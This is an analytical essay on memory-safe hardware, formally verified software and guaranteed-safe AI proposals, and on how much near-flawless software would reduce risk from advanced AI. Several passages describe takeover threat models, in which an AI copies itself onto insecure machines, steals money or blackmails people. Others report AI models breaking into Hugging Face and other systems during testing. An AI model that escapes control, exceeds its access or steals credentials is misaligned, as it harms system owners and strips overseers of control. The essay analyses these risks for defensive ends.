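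A CHERI pointer is in effect an object capability for a stretch of memory. A browser could create a compartment inside a single program by giving an image library a pointer to one picture and nothing else. Keeping compartments isolated is difficult in real software. *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux* (2026) examined two operating systems adapted for CHERI and found that programs can accidentally leak capabilities from one compartment to another.

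CHERI's main attraction is that old C code usually needs little or no change beyond recompiling. Watson and colleagues, several of whom developed CHERI, report that programmers have adapted the FreeBSD operating system, the KDE desktop and NGINX to run on Morello, Arm's experimental CHERI processor. On such a processor, NGINX's old overflow should only stop the program, as it would in Rust. UKRI (2025), the British research funder that backed much of this work, says that CHERI could have prevented every known memory vulnerability in millions of lines of recompiled legacy code. CHERI may have prevented attackers from using those vulnerabilities to take over, but the bugs remain in the code and can still cause crashes.

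CHERI's protection requires more memory for pointers, space on the chip for the checks, and extra work while the program runs to prevent use-after-free errors. The CHERI Alliance's *Recent advances in CHERI enhancing stability, maturity, and accessibility* reports an average overhead of 3.8 per cent in recent benchmarks. The alliance exists to promote CHERI, and it acknowledges that earlier projects had problems with poorly optimised hardware and software.

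Commercial chips have only just arrived. In November 2025, the developers of CHERIoT, a version of CHERI for the small processors inside appliances and industrial equipment, released version 1.0 of its specification. In March 2026, CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026) announced the first chip, which runs at up to 250 megahertz, a small fraction of a server processor's speed. The sums involved are still tiny for the chip industry. By September, the chip's maker, SCI Semiconductor, had orders worth just over £2 million and £7.7 million in government contracts, according to Today's Startup News' *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M* (2026).

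Larger processors depend on unfinished standards and tools. In May 2026, LLVM's *[RISC-V][MC] Introduce initial support for RVY (CHERI)* (2026) added initial support for CHERI on RISC-V, an open processor design, to the LLVM compiler. The change was based on a draft of the standard. The British government is paying for some of the next steps, including a £5 million contract for a security chip for critical infrastructure. Data centres will probably take much longer. One policy that Watson and colleagues imagine would give them fifteen years to adopt strong memory safety in the software that separates government systems from those of other customers.

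### SAFE and the case for starting again

Around the time HACMS began, DARPA was also funding SAFE, a more radical project that aimed to replace the processor, operating system and programming language together. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, interviewed two SAFE researchers about how far such work could go.

In *Greg Morrisett on Secure and Reliable Systems*, Morrisett, a computer scientist then at Harvard, explained that SAFE's hardware enforced type safety. The processor distinguished pointers from numbers and code from data, and it stopped any program that tried to use a number as a pointer or run data as code. CHERI offers some of the same protection. SAFE's other main feature was information-flow tracking. Every piece of data carried a label such as "secret" or "public", and when the processor combined two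 values, it also labelled the result. For example, adding a secret number to a public number gave a secret number. If a program reversed a password before sending it out, the reversed copy would still be labelled secret, so the system could block it.

The goal was non-interference, which means that secrets have no effect on what an outsider can observe. If P(x, s) is a program's public output given public input x and secret s, non-interference requires that P(x, s) = P(x, s′) for every x, s and s′. For example, if the output is the same whatever the password is, an outsider can't learn anything about the password from it.

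The SAFE team had hoped to verify its operating system's running code, as Heiser's group had done with its own. In *Benjamin Pierce on clean-slate security architectures*, Pierce, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, said that the code was too big and changing too fast for a small team. The researchers instead proved properties of simplified models of the most important mechanisms. One proof showed that label tracking preserved non-interference on a simplified version of the hardware. They tested larger parts of the system on many random inputs, checking each result against the specification.

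Muehlhauser asked how much security this compromise gave up. Pierce offered a rough scale on which a well-engineered but unverified system scores 1 and a fully verified operating system scores 8. A finished version of SAFE, with its partial proofs and random tests, might score 4. Pierce called this a gut feeling, and the scores aren't tied to a rate of break-ins, so a system that scores 8 wouldn't necessarily have an eighth as many break-ins as one that scores 1. Still, the scores reflect a specialist's judgment that partial verification adds a good deal of security and full verification adds a lot more.

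Some people Muehlhauser had spoken to doubted that proofs add much, because they thought most security problems come from dangers that nobody foresaw and that the specification therefore omits. Pierce accepted that proofs don't remove unforeseen vulnerabilities, but still expected verified systems to be more secure, because writing a specification forces someone to think carefully about what the system should do. Attempting the proof also exposes some mistakes in the specification. The record of seL4 supports Pierce on ordinary coding errors. It is weaker evidence on the sceptics' point, because it is easier to specify what a kernel should do than what software for a shop or a hospital should do.

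Both researchers thought that adding security to a finished system works badly. Morrisett said the email program Sendmail had a long history of security problems, while qmail, which its author had designed as a secure replacement, had only one potentially serious bug that he knew of. Pierce described writing Unison, a program that keeps files on two computers in sync. Its specification required every file to be either fully updated or untouched whenever the program stopped, which could happen at any moment, and this affected code throughout the program. Pierce thought it would have been nearly impossible to find all those places afterwards.

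But Morrisett also thought that rebuilding everything was too expensive. Windows XP alone had more than 50 million lines of code. Morrisett wanted tools that owners of old software could adopt gradually, where a little effort would provide some assurance and more effort would provide much more.

HACMS is consistent with Pierce's view, even though Boeing added strong security to an existing helicopter. Its engineers rewrote the parts that security depended on. They left the old Linux software insecure but put it where its flaws could do little harm. This is an encouraging precedent for owners of legacy code, provided they can separate the critical parts from the rest.

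SAFE remained a prototype, but some work from the same DARPA programme reached the market. *The next cybersecurity battleground is inside the processor* (Turner, 2026) describes CoreGuard, a hardware add-on from Dover Microsystems that checks each instruction against security rules.

### When the hardware misbehaves

Pierce stopped the scale at 8 because every proof rests on assumptions, and an attacker with physical access might use a hair dryer to make the processor misbehave. Hardware errors also happen by accident, as when a stored 0 turns into a 1 without any program changing it. Schreyer (2026), in *CHERI under Fault Injection*, cites a Mozilla engineer's estimate that such errors may have caused about 25,000 of some 470,000 crash reports in one week.

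CHERI's designers exclude physical attacks from its guarantees. Schreyer simulated faults in a CHERI processor and found that one or two precisely placed errors could defeat its protection. Such errors are much harder to cause in a real chip than in a simulation. CHERI still makes attacks more difficult, because an attacker on an ordinary processor wouldn't need to cause these errors at all. Memory that detects and corrects errors would help, as would keeping unauthorized people away from the machine.

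Hardware can also leak secrets while working as designed. Programs on the same processor often share its cache, a small store of recently used data, so one program's activity can change how long another's work takes. By measuring those times, a hostile program may learn something about the other program's secrets without reading its memory. This is called a timing side channel, and seL4's confidentiality proof doesn't cover it. The danger is greatest on rented servers, where different customers' programs may share a processor. A customer with valuable secrets can avoid sharing one by renting a whole machine, which costs more.

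## How much of the risk from advanced AI would near-flawless software remove?

Near-flawless software would probably remove a substantial minority of the risk. It would stop most break-ins that begin with a programming error, which are one of the main ways an AI system, or a person using one, can get into other people's computers. It would do much less about stolen passwords and deceived employees, and almost nothing about an AI system that misuses access its owner gave it.

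Suppose that new software contained almost no exploitable flaws, and that owners had replaced or repaired nearly all legacy code, including the code in routers, cameras and factory machines. Nobody is close to achieving either, but assuming both separates the question of benefit from the question of cost. If the benefit were small even then, the cost would hardly matter.

### Why an AI system would need to break in

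A model on a developer's servers can produce text and use whatever tools the developer has connected to it. To do great harm by itself, it would also need things like money, control of machines that act in the physical world, and computers that could run copies of it after the developer switched off the original. It could get all of these by exploiting software flaws. People who worry about an AI takeover often describe a system that copies itself onto badly protected machines, uses them to take over many more, empties their owners' bank accounts, and pays or blackmails people to do what it can't. Criminals of ordinary intelligence already do each of these things.

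Software attacks also scale unusually well, because once an exploit works, an attacker can use it against every machine that has the same flaw with almost no extra effort.

*Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* argues that the world must be safe from cyberattack before it can be safe from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper defines as AI that exceeds people at every intellectual task. Even if the first AGI is confined to a perfect sandbox, the paper argues, knowledge of how to build one will spread, and somebody will release one. After that, the only limits on it will be the rules that other systems enforce, such as a bank's rule that only the account holder can move money. An attacker who controls the bank's operating system can ignore that rule.

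Peterson and colleagues would also rather have many AI systems, with different owners and purposes, hold each other in check than try to give one supreme system perfect values. That plan depends on secure computers too, since an AI system that could hijack the others would soon have nothing to keep it in check. But they consider security necessary for safety and don't claim that it is sufficient. They point out that restricting what an agent may do doesn't address whether the agent gains by misbehaving.

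The case for better software is easier to make for AI systems that are not vastly more capable than people. Suppose a prototype has bad aims that its developer's tests would have revealed within a month, but it escapes in the second week. Or suppose a developer pauses work on a dangerous model, and someone steals the unfinished version and runs it. Better software could prevent either disaster, provided the developer uses the time this gains well. Better software would also help if AI stays much better at writing code than at handling physical objects, because an AI system that can't break into computers would then have to work through people or slow, clumsy machines.

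### Does the software have to be perfect?

Sceptics answer that an attacker needs only one flaw. If defenders removed 990 of a system's 1,000 exploitable flaws, a human intruder might give up. But an AI system that searches far better than any person would find one of the remaining ten, so the defenders' work would have added very little protection.

This objection is strongest if flaws never run out. *Cybersecurity after Mythos* predicts a revival of an old dispute, associated with Dan Geer of the investment firm In-Q-Tel, about whether software vulnerabilities are finite or infinite. If they are finite, defenders with good AI tools could find nearly all of them. Suppose attackers and defenders search the same program independently. Attackers can use 99 of every 100 flaws they discover if defenders find only 1 per cent of the flaws, but only 10 if defenders find 90 per cent. But the search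 never ends if every update adds new flaws or every new model can find subtler ones.

Safe languages and proofs largely avoid this dispute because they don't depend on finding each flaw. If Rust's rules exclude use-after-free errors from a piece of code, no attacker can exploit one there, however capable. The attacker has to target something the guarantee doesn't cover, such as the hardware or the administrator, which even seL4's proofs leave out. The Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* likewise recommends preventing flaws as the best remedy, though it warns that this can mean extra effort or rewriting old software.

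So the sceptics are right about finding bugs one at a time, at least while many remain. Their case is weaker against methods that rule out a whole class of error, although a determined attacker will still try the other classes.

### When any one of a hundred targets will do

How much the remaining flaws matter also depends on what the attacker needs. Suppose there are n targets, the attacker has the same independent chance p of breaking each, and any one of them will do. The chance that at least one falls is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If the attacker has to get through k barriers instead, and all of them must fall, the chance is pᵏ. For 100 targets and three barriers, the results are very different:

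| Chance of breaking each one | At least one of 100 targets falls | All three barriers fall |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50% | almost 100% | 12.5% |
| 5% | 99.4% | 0.0125% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 0.0000001% |

With 100 targets, making each one ten times harder to break barely reduces the chance that at least one attack succeeds. To bring that chance down to 50 per cent, defenders would have to keep p, the chance of a successful attack on each target, below 0.7 per cent. With 10,000 targets, they would have to keep it below 0.007 per cent.

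An AI system looking for any spare computer to run on is in roughly this position, as is a gang that will take a ransom from anybody. Many small organisations have avoided attack only because others were more attractive targets, which Peterson and colleagues compare to escaping a bear by outrunning someone else. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), organisations that spend little on security have assumed that attackers had too little reason to target them, and AI undermines that assumption by making attacks cheaper. Attackers can then afford to try more targets, which raises n in the formula.

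The formula understates the benefit of better software for some kinds of harm. An attacker who tries all 100 targets captures 50 on average if each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of success, and five if the chance is 5 per cent. At least one attempt almost certainly succeeds in both cases, but the lower rate spares 45 organisations. For ordinary crime, where the damage grows with the number of victims, that is close to a tenfold improvement. The number of captured targets also matters to an AI system that needs thousands of computers. It matters least when a single foothold is enough, such as when a model needs one place to store a copy of its weights.

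### When several barriers must fall

The same engineering helps far more when an attacker has to break several barriers in a row. With three barriers, cutting the chance of breaking each from 50 to 5 per cent makes success a thousand times less likely. An attacker who wants one particular thing faces something like this. For example, a thief who wants a certain developer's newest model might have to enter the company's network, take over a server that handles the weights and then get a large file out unnoticed. The attackers of the DARPA helicopter also had a specific goal, and controlling the camera software didn't help them unless they could also get past the kernel and the mission manager's checks.

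Electricity grids may be the most important example outside AI companies. Peterson and colleagues cite an estimate from the insurance market Lloyd's that a cyberattack on the American grid could cost up to $1 trillion. They say that their most urgent recommendation by far is to rebuild grid software around object capabilities.

Real systems mix the two patterns. A thief may have to pass three barriers, but each barrier has many ways through it. If each has 20 independent weak points and the thief has a 5 per cent chance at each point, the chance of passing one barrier is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent, and the chance of passing all three is 26 per cent. If engineers reduce the weak points to three per barrier, the chance of passing all three falls to 0.3 per cent. A small kernel with narrow channels reduces the number of weak points in this way, while a safe language mostly makes each one less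 likely to contain a usable flaw.

### Shared flaws

These calculations assume that breaking one target doesn't help the attacker break the next, which is often false. If the three barriers all run the same version of Linux, one kernel flaw may let an attacker through all of them. Suppose the attacker has an independent 5 per cent chance of breaking each barrier, plus a 1 per cent chance of having a flaw that works on all three. The chance of getting through all three rises from 0.0125 per cent to about 1 per cent, roughly 80 times higher. Almost all of that risk comes from the shared flaw, so a fourth barrier of the same kind would reduce it very little.

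If the hundred separate targets all run the same program, and the only way in is a flaw that the attacker has a 5 per cent chance of finding, the chance that at least one target falls drops from 99.4 per cent to 5 per cent. But if one falls, all can. The average number of victims is still five, but most years have none and an occasional year has a hundred.

One such disaster happened in January 2003, when the SQL Slammer worm (a program that spreads itself from machine to machine) disrupted the internet worldwide by exploiting a widespread flaw. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, recalls working on the security team of an investment bank that cut off its internet access for a week while staff installed the patch. Healey thinks AI may bring back a period when widespread flaws cause most incidents, after years when deceptive intrusions did.

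If many organisations adopt one secure kernel, a mistake in it could do a lot of damage. A proof makes such a mistake much less likely but doesn't cover the hardware, which the organisations may also share. For the few systems that matter most, building successive barriers from different software on different processors would be sensible, even though it would cost more than carefully proving one design and using it everywhere.

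### Does delay help against a fast attacker?

Security engineers use "defence in depth" to mean having several layers of protection. Some layers can stop an attacker completely, so the attacker needs a separate flaw to get through each one. Others, such as dividing up a network so that an intruder has to explore it, mainly slow the intruder down. Delay helps only if somebody notices the attack and responds before it succeeds, and AI leaves less time for that. *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), from the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, predicts that AI will shorten the main stages of an attack.

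The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models gives some idea of how fast AI attackers can work. Much of the activity took place within 13 hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 events in the attackers' log and describes the attackers moving between the company's systems over a weekend. An hour's delay at each barrier might have been enough against a human team that had to sleep, but it wouldn't have held up these models until Monday.

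Defenders can speed up as well. Hugging Face used AI to detect and reconstruct the intrusion, and finished in hours an analysis that would normally take days. It has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. But alerts help only if people judge them correctly. The Next Web reports that an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged the models' behaviour on 27 June, weeks before the break-in became public, and that staff on call decided the test could continue.

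A fast attacker can also retry. Suppose a barrier stops 95 per cent of attempts, each attempt is independent, and the attacker keeps any progress. The attacker then has a 51 per cent chance of passing the barrier within 14 attempts. With 14 attempts at each of three such barriers, the chance of passing them all is 13 per cent, slightly higher than if each barrier stopped half of all attempts and the attacker had one try at each. But retrying doesn't help against a barrier that works because the flaw doesn't exist. Speed is therefore a reason to prefer software that rules out errors over layers that mainly slow an intruder down.

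### Ways in that need no flaw

In 2026, security researchers disagreed about whether finding new vulnerabilities was the main danger from AI. Those who doubted it pointed out that large software companies had coped with newly discovered flaws for decades and could issue patches much faster if they had to. They worried more about AI studying each published patch to work out how to attack machines that hadn't installed it, writing messages tailored to trick particular people, and using one hacked engineer's accounts to reach that engineer's colleagues. Others replied that much important software depends on a single unpaid maintainer, who can't issue 20 patches a month, and that hospitals and airlines must test each change before they install it.

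Saxe's *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks* responds skeptically to alarm about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding software flaws. Saxe argues that attackers choose the easiest method that gets them what they want, and that most already succeed with fraudulent emails, reused passwords and flaws that have been public for some time. Saxe adds that cheap AI conversation, voices and fake video had produced far fewer attacks than many people predicted, even though they are easier to use than a new exploit.

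A reader disputed this last point in a comment on the essay, citing American figures in which reported losses from internet crime rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025. The figures are a fair challenge to the idea that little has changed. But the rise began before convincing AI chatbots existed, and we can't tell from the totals how much of it AI caused.

Near-flawless software would remove more of the problems on the doubters' list than they might expect. There would be few patches for attackers to study, and the maintainer and the hospital would have little to install. Saxe counts exploiting known flaws among attackers' usual methods, and those flaws would mostly disappear along with new ones. Attackers could still send fraudulent messages and misuse accounts.

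Stolen credentials (passwords, access keys and similar proofs of identity) are the largest gap in the protection near-flawless software would offer. At Hugging Face the models got in through software flaws, but SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* attributes most of their progress after that to exposed credentials. The Next Web reports that the models read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. Suppose flawless software still leaves the attacker a 5 per cent chance of finding a working password for each of the hundred targets in the earlier example. The chance of getting into at least one is then 99.4 per cent. The three barriers stay strong if each needs a different password, but not if one administrator's key opens them all.

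Better operating systems can limit this damage without preventing the theft. In an operating system built on object capabilities, a program that converts data files would hold no keys to the company's other servers, so an intruder who took over the program couldn't steal any from it.

An AI system may be able to get computers or files without exploiting a software flaw. If it had money, it could rent computers as any customer does, or pay a person to rent them. It could bribe an employee to copy a file, or persuade them to, perhaps by posing as their manager. Banks and cloud companies can make this harder by checking who their customers are, and employers can require two people to approve a risky action. These measures are useful, but they depend on judgment that can't be built into a kernel.

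Near-flawless software also can't prevent harm if the AI system already has the access it needs. Suppose the shop from earlier uses an AI agent to handle complaints and lets it issue refunds. If the agent starts refunding customers who leave good reviews, every program involved is working correctly. The shop can limit the loss by capping each refund and giving the agent no access to card numbers, but it can't eliminate the loss without taking away the permission that makes the agent useful. An AI developer that lets its models write and install the company's own software faces the same problem, with far higher stakes.

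### How far each problem would shrink

Attacks by people using AI would fall, though perhaps only by about a third, because many begin with a deceived person or a stolen password and other attackers would switch to those methods. A lower success rate also doesn't guarantee less total harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) separately estimates AI's effect on the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the harm each success does. Its estimates come from a structured survey of human experts and from language models playing the part of experts. Both groups judged how scores on hacking tests would translate into real attacks, and a simulation combined their answers. The results suggest that AI will make attacks more effective, faster and wider-reaching. If AI leads to ten times as many attempts while better software makes each a tenth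 as likely to succeed, the number of successful attacks stays the same instead of growing tenfold.

Near-flawless software might cut break-ins by AI systems acting on their own by about half. OpenAI's models depended on software flaws both to escape and to break in, while Anthropic's had an open connection and used basic techniques such as guessing passwords. Axios reports that Meta's models also broke into real systems during testing. The estimate of half is a guess based on very few incidents, all of them accidents during testing. A model trying to escape permanently might search harder for the remaining routes.

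Near-flawless software could make it thousands of times harder to steal model weights by purely technical means, because the thief needs one particular file and has to pass several barriers to reach it. But the total risk from theft might fall by only 30 per cent or so, because thieves could turn to insiders, a method DasSarma already considered more effective, or copy a model's abilities by questioning it. The risk would fall much further if the developer also limited what any single employee could take.

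The risk from ordinary bugs in the software that trains and runs models should fall the most, perhaps by 70 per cent, because there is no attacker who could switch to another method. A hole like the one in OpenAI's testing interface would be unlikely to survive. A misplaced minus sign in the reward code would be eliminated only if the specification stated which way the reward should go.

Correct software would remove almost none of the risk from a model that pursues the wrong aims through access it already has. Any harm such a model does by breaking into other systems is counted under break-ins.

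The total depends on how much of the danger each problem accounts for. Two people who accept these rough reductions could therefore reach different totals if one worries mainly about human attackers and the other thinks most of the danger comes from models with the wrong aims that never need to break in.

| Problem | Reduction | Share of risk, first person | Share of risk, second person |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
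| People attacking with AI | 30% | 40% | 10% |
| AI systems breaking in on their own | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Theft of model weights | 30% | 20% | 5% |
| Bugs in a model's own software | 70% | 10% | 5% |
| Wrong aims, using existing access | 0% | 10% | 70% |
| **Total risk removed** | | **35%** | **13%** |

These numbers are illustrative, and no study has measured them, but they give a sense of which disagreements matter. If near-flawless software prevented half of the harm from human attackers instead of 30 per cent, the first person's total would rise by eight percentage points and the second person's by two. Both changes are smaller than the 22-point gap between their totals, which comes entirely from their different views of where the danger lies.

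## Can verified software make an AI system itself safe?

Verified software can limit what an AI system can do, but it can't show that the system will make good choices within those limits. Some researchers hope to prove things about an AI system's behaviour as well as about the program that runs it. If they succeeded, better software would also reduce the danger from models with the wrong aims.

### Correct arithmetic and honest advice

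A neural network mostly multiplies and adds. Suppose a tiny one advises people whether to see a doctor about a headache. It multiplies the pain score by one weight and the number of days by another, adds the results, and recommends a doctor if the total is positive. With weights of 2 and 1, a pain score of 3 and four days of headache give 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the network recommends a doctor. If training had produced weights of −2 and −1, the total would be −10 and the network would not recommend a doctor for the same patient.

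A programmer can prove that the code for this sum is correct. The specification would require that, for all weights w and all inputs x, the program returns w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ to within a stated rounding error. The proof is useful because a bug could corrupt every answer. But it holds for both harmful and helpful weights, so it can't be evidence about which kind the network has. The same is true of a large language model, which multiplies tables of numbers called matrices. Verified matrix multiplication guarantees that an answer follows from the model's weights, but the answer could still be a lie.

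A proof about a network's behaviour must show that, with one particular set of weights, the output is acceptable for every input in some range. Engineers can do this for small networks. Suppose a network sets a motor's speed to 2a − b, or to zero if that is negative, where a and b are sensor readings between 0 and 1. Since 2a − b can't exceed 2, the speed stays between 0 and 2 for all of the infinitely many possible readings, and nobody has to test them one by one.

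In larger networks these bounds become too loose to be useful, because simple versions of the method don't keep track of how numbers are related. For example, if a lies between 0 and 1 and the method treats two copies of a as unrelated, it gives a − a a range of −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who wants powerful systems to carry proofs of safety, accepts that such methods probably won't be practical for transformers, the networks behind today's language models. He was commenting on Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of this kind of research.

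Even with better methods, someone would have to define acceptable behaviour. This is easy for a motor's speed limit, which is just a number. It is much harder to write a formula that distinguishes honest advice from misleading advice, especially since misleading advice can consist entirely of true sentences.

### Running only what carries a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, suggest a way around the difficulty, which is to learn from powerful networks without deploying them. Networks are good at learning because training can improve their weights a little at a time, while a small change to an ordinary program usually breaks it. Once a network has found a good method, the two researchers argue, ordinary code can carry out that method just as efficiently. Their plan has five steps:

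1. Train a network until it does a task well.
2. Turn its method into ordinary code. The AI system might write the code itself, or a second system might study the network's weights and activity to work out what it computes, which researchers call mechanistic interpretability.
3. Have people write the specification, with AI helping them to notice omissions.
4. Have AI produce a program and a proof that the program meets the specification.
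5. Build processors and operating systems that refuse to run a program unless its proof passes a check.

One proposed practice problem is to train a network to sort lists and then recover a sorting algorithm from it. The short specification requires the output to contain the same items as the input, in sorted order. After proving that the recovered code meets this specification, researchers could discard the network.

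Proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 doctoral thesis, is a program that comes with a proof, so nobody has to trust its author. Finding a proof can be extremely hard. If every step offers two choices, a 40-step proof has about a trillion candidates, although splitting it into two 20-step proofs leaves only about two million. Checking a finished proof is easy, and a checker for the proof language Metamath takes only 300 lines of Python. People could therefore let an AI system with bad aims write both the program and the proof, as long as it didn't write the checker.

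Tegmark and Omohundro would extend these checks to physical machines. In their example, terrorists try to use AI to design a virus and drones to spread it. Processors would not run the uncertified design program, DNA synthesis machines would not fill the order, and the drones would not take off. The scheme would require every maker of powerful hardware to take part.

"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" argues that a computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, some sequence of events must violate it. A capable enough adversary may find that sequence. The argument is right about a complete mathematical description of a computer, but a proof can exist and still be too long for anyone to find. Just 300 bits of memory have more possible states than the observable universe has atoms, and there isn't always a shortcut to checking them.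 The argument also doesn't show that the description matches the real machine.

Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that an AI system may need to reach the level of AGI before it can turn its own knowledge into code, which some researchers think would be too late. They also recommend starting with easier specifications than "don't drive humanity extinct", such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. That specification is easy to write, but it doesn't keep out a thief with a stolen password. They mention that for 15 years the code guarding American nuclear missiles against unauthorised launch was "00000000". Verifying the lock's software would not have stopped anyone who entered that code.

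### Keeping the network behind a gatekeeper

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues including Tegmark and Omohundro, describes a broader family of approaches. Each combines a world model (a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings), a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks proposed actions against both. The network can stay in use, but its actions must pass through a small trusted program called a gatekeeper. In Omohundro's version, the network must submit a proof with each proposed action, and the gatekeeper blocks the action if the proof fails.

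The shop's complaints agent could send its refund requests through a simple gatekeeper that needs no proof from the agent. The specification might be that no refund exceeds what the customer paid and no order gets two refunds. The gatekeeper would look up the order and check both conditions. A proof that the gatekeeper's code is correct would cover every request the agent could send, so nobody would need to understand the agent. The agent could still refund customers who leave good reviews, as long as each refund met both conditions.

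For the shop, the order database can serve as the world model, but models of a power grid or a human body are approximations, which weakens the guarantee. Suppose a proof shows that an action has at most a probability ε of causing harm in the model, and the model has a probability δ of omitting something important. The real risk could then be as high as δ + (1 − δ)ε. If ε is one in a million and δ is 1 per cent, the risk could be just over 1 per cent. Nearly all of that risk comes from what the model may omit, so improving the proof would barely reduce it.

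### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson, whose critique Ammann counts among the two most substantive, thinks that good enough models won't be available soon for the dangers that matter most. A proof applies to symbols and rules, but engineers have no complete set of rules for the physical world that they can compute with. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory exhaustively checked the design of a computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The check gave them a guarantee about the design's internal logic, but it couldn't rule out a faulty transistor, let alone a failed landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly a fifth of the failure risk to software. On those figures, flawless software would reduce the failure rate from about 50 to 40 per cent.

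Dickson's hardest case is a machine that can prove a DNA sequence harmless. To predict exactly what a new virus does to people, it would have to simulate a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, and a body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. The simulation would need both accurate rules for how the body works and accurate starting data. When Google scientists mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, the map took up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes) and still contained errors that people had to correct by hand.

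Dickson also doubts that a buyer could tell whether a proof describes the physical machine in front of them, which might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor. This is even harder for a chatbot user, who can't see the computer running the chatbot.

### Can a cautious model be good enough?

The defenders reply that Dickson is asking for more precision than they need. Agustín Martínez Suñé, now the science lead of a British programme in this field, points out that the approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero, because a specification can limit the probability of harm. Ammann adds that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct at both 20 and 49, and a safety proof may need no more than that. Ammann would also monitor the running system and switch to a trusted backup if observations stopped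 matching the model. In the formula, monitoring reduces the harm from a faulty model, but it can't help if the disaster is the first sign that the model is wrong.

However, a model that treats every message as possibly manipulative will never wrongly approve one, because it will block them all. One commenter on Ammann's reply asked how anyone would build a cautious model of human psychology that still allowed useful conversation. Another, who had attended the workshop where the researchers drafted the 2024 proposal, dismissed the project as "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. A defender thought this was unfair to proposals less than two years old.

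Omohundro's more practical answer on DNA is for a biosafety board to list permitted sequences and for the synthesis machine to refuse anything else. Nobody would need to simulate a body, because comparing a sequence with a list is a digital task that engineers can specify exactly. This is a weaker guarantee than the one in the 2023 paper, which described AI that would only produce biochemical designs "provably safe for humans". With a list, people judge what is safe and the software enforces their judgment, so a scientist with a new sequence has to wait for approval.

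Dickson's objections are strong against proofs that an AI system will do no harm in the world at large, but much weaker against proofs of narrow rules about digital systems, where the relevant facts are already in the computer. Dickson also expects formal verification to remain useful for finding bugs in important software.

### What ARIA is paying for

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into this field through *Safeguarded AI*, a programme that began in 2024 under Dalrymple. It originally aimed to have advanced AI do valuable work in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials, with a gatekeeper checking the AI's output. That work was meant to persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only with such a gatekeeper.

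In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million strand of the programme that would have developed specialised AI for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were likely to gain many of the same abilities anyway. ARIA moved the money to open-source tools that help AI agents write and check proofs. It later dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the programme's first priority. Ammann writes in the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA also says that rapid progress disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Anyone who can download a model can run it without a gatekeeper.

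Ammann now directs the programme, and ARIA's chief executive is Kathleen Fisher, who founded the helicopter project at DARPA. The agency is funding eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It is also accepting more proposals, with a budget of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an essay on the £20 million the programme is offering, lists operating systems, browsers and compilers among the possible targets. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and an independent red team attacks their work in each cycle. ARIA wants machine-checked proofs of the main security properties, with the assumptions clearly stated.

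ARIA's *Funded projects* still lists some active work towards the wider goal, at Oxford on certifying AI agents and at Southampton, Heriot-Watt and Strathclyde on the logical foundations of verified machine learning. But the programme ends in late 2027, and its change of direction suggests that even people who want proofs about AI behaviour expect quicker results from ordinary software. ARIA attributed the change to the speed of AI progress and the state of international politics, so it doesn't show that the broader goal is impossible.

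The programme's director and its critic largely agree that better proofs won't be enough on their own. Dickson expected AI to help more with proofs than with models and specifications. Ammann writes that as proofs scale up, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. MIRI had similarly argued that designing a safe system is harder than verifying one. Ammann also lists another of Dickson's complaints as an unsolved problem: how an outsider can know that a proof applies to the system in question.

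### Which claims a secure system can support

A safe language or operating system can support claims about what the AI system's software computes and what the AI system can access, but not about the effects of actions that the owner allows.

| Claim | Can verified software support it? | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| The program computes the model's output correctly | Yes | The hardware and compiler work |
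| The agent can't open the file of card numbers | Yes | The access rules are right, and no other program passes the numbers on |
| No refund exceeds what the customer paid | Yes | The order records are right |
| The machine makes only approved DNA sequences | Partly | The list is sound, and nobody has altered the machine |
| The agent's advice is honest | No | |
| The agent won't talk an employee into helping it | No | |

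Engineers may be unable to prove even a claim about other computers. Suppose the shop lets its agent send requests to any website. Engineers could prove that outsiders can't take over the program that runs the agent, because they have that program's code. But they would need a description of every server the agent might contact to prove that its requests will never trigger an unknown flaw in one of them. They could instead restrict the agent to a few approved sites, which is easy to enforce but makes the agent less useful.

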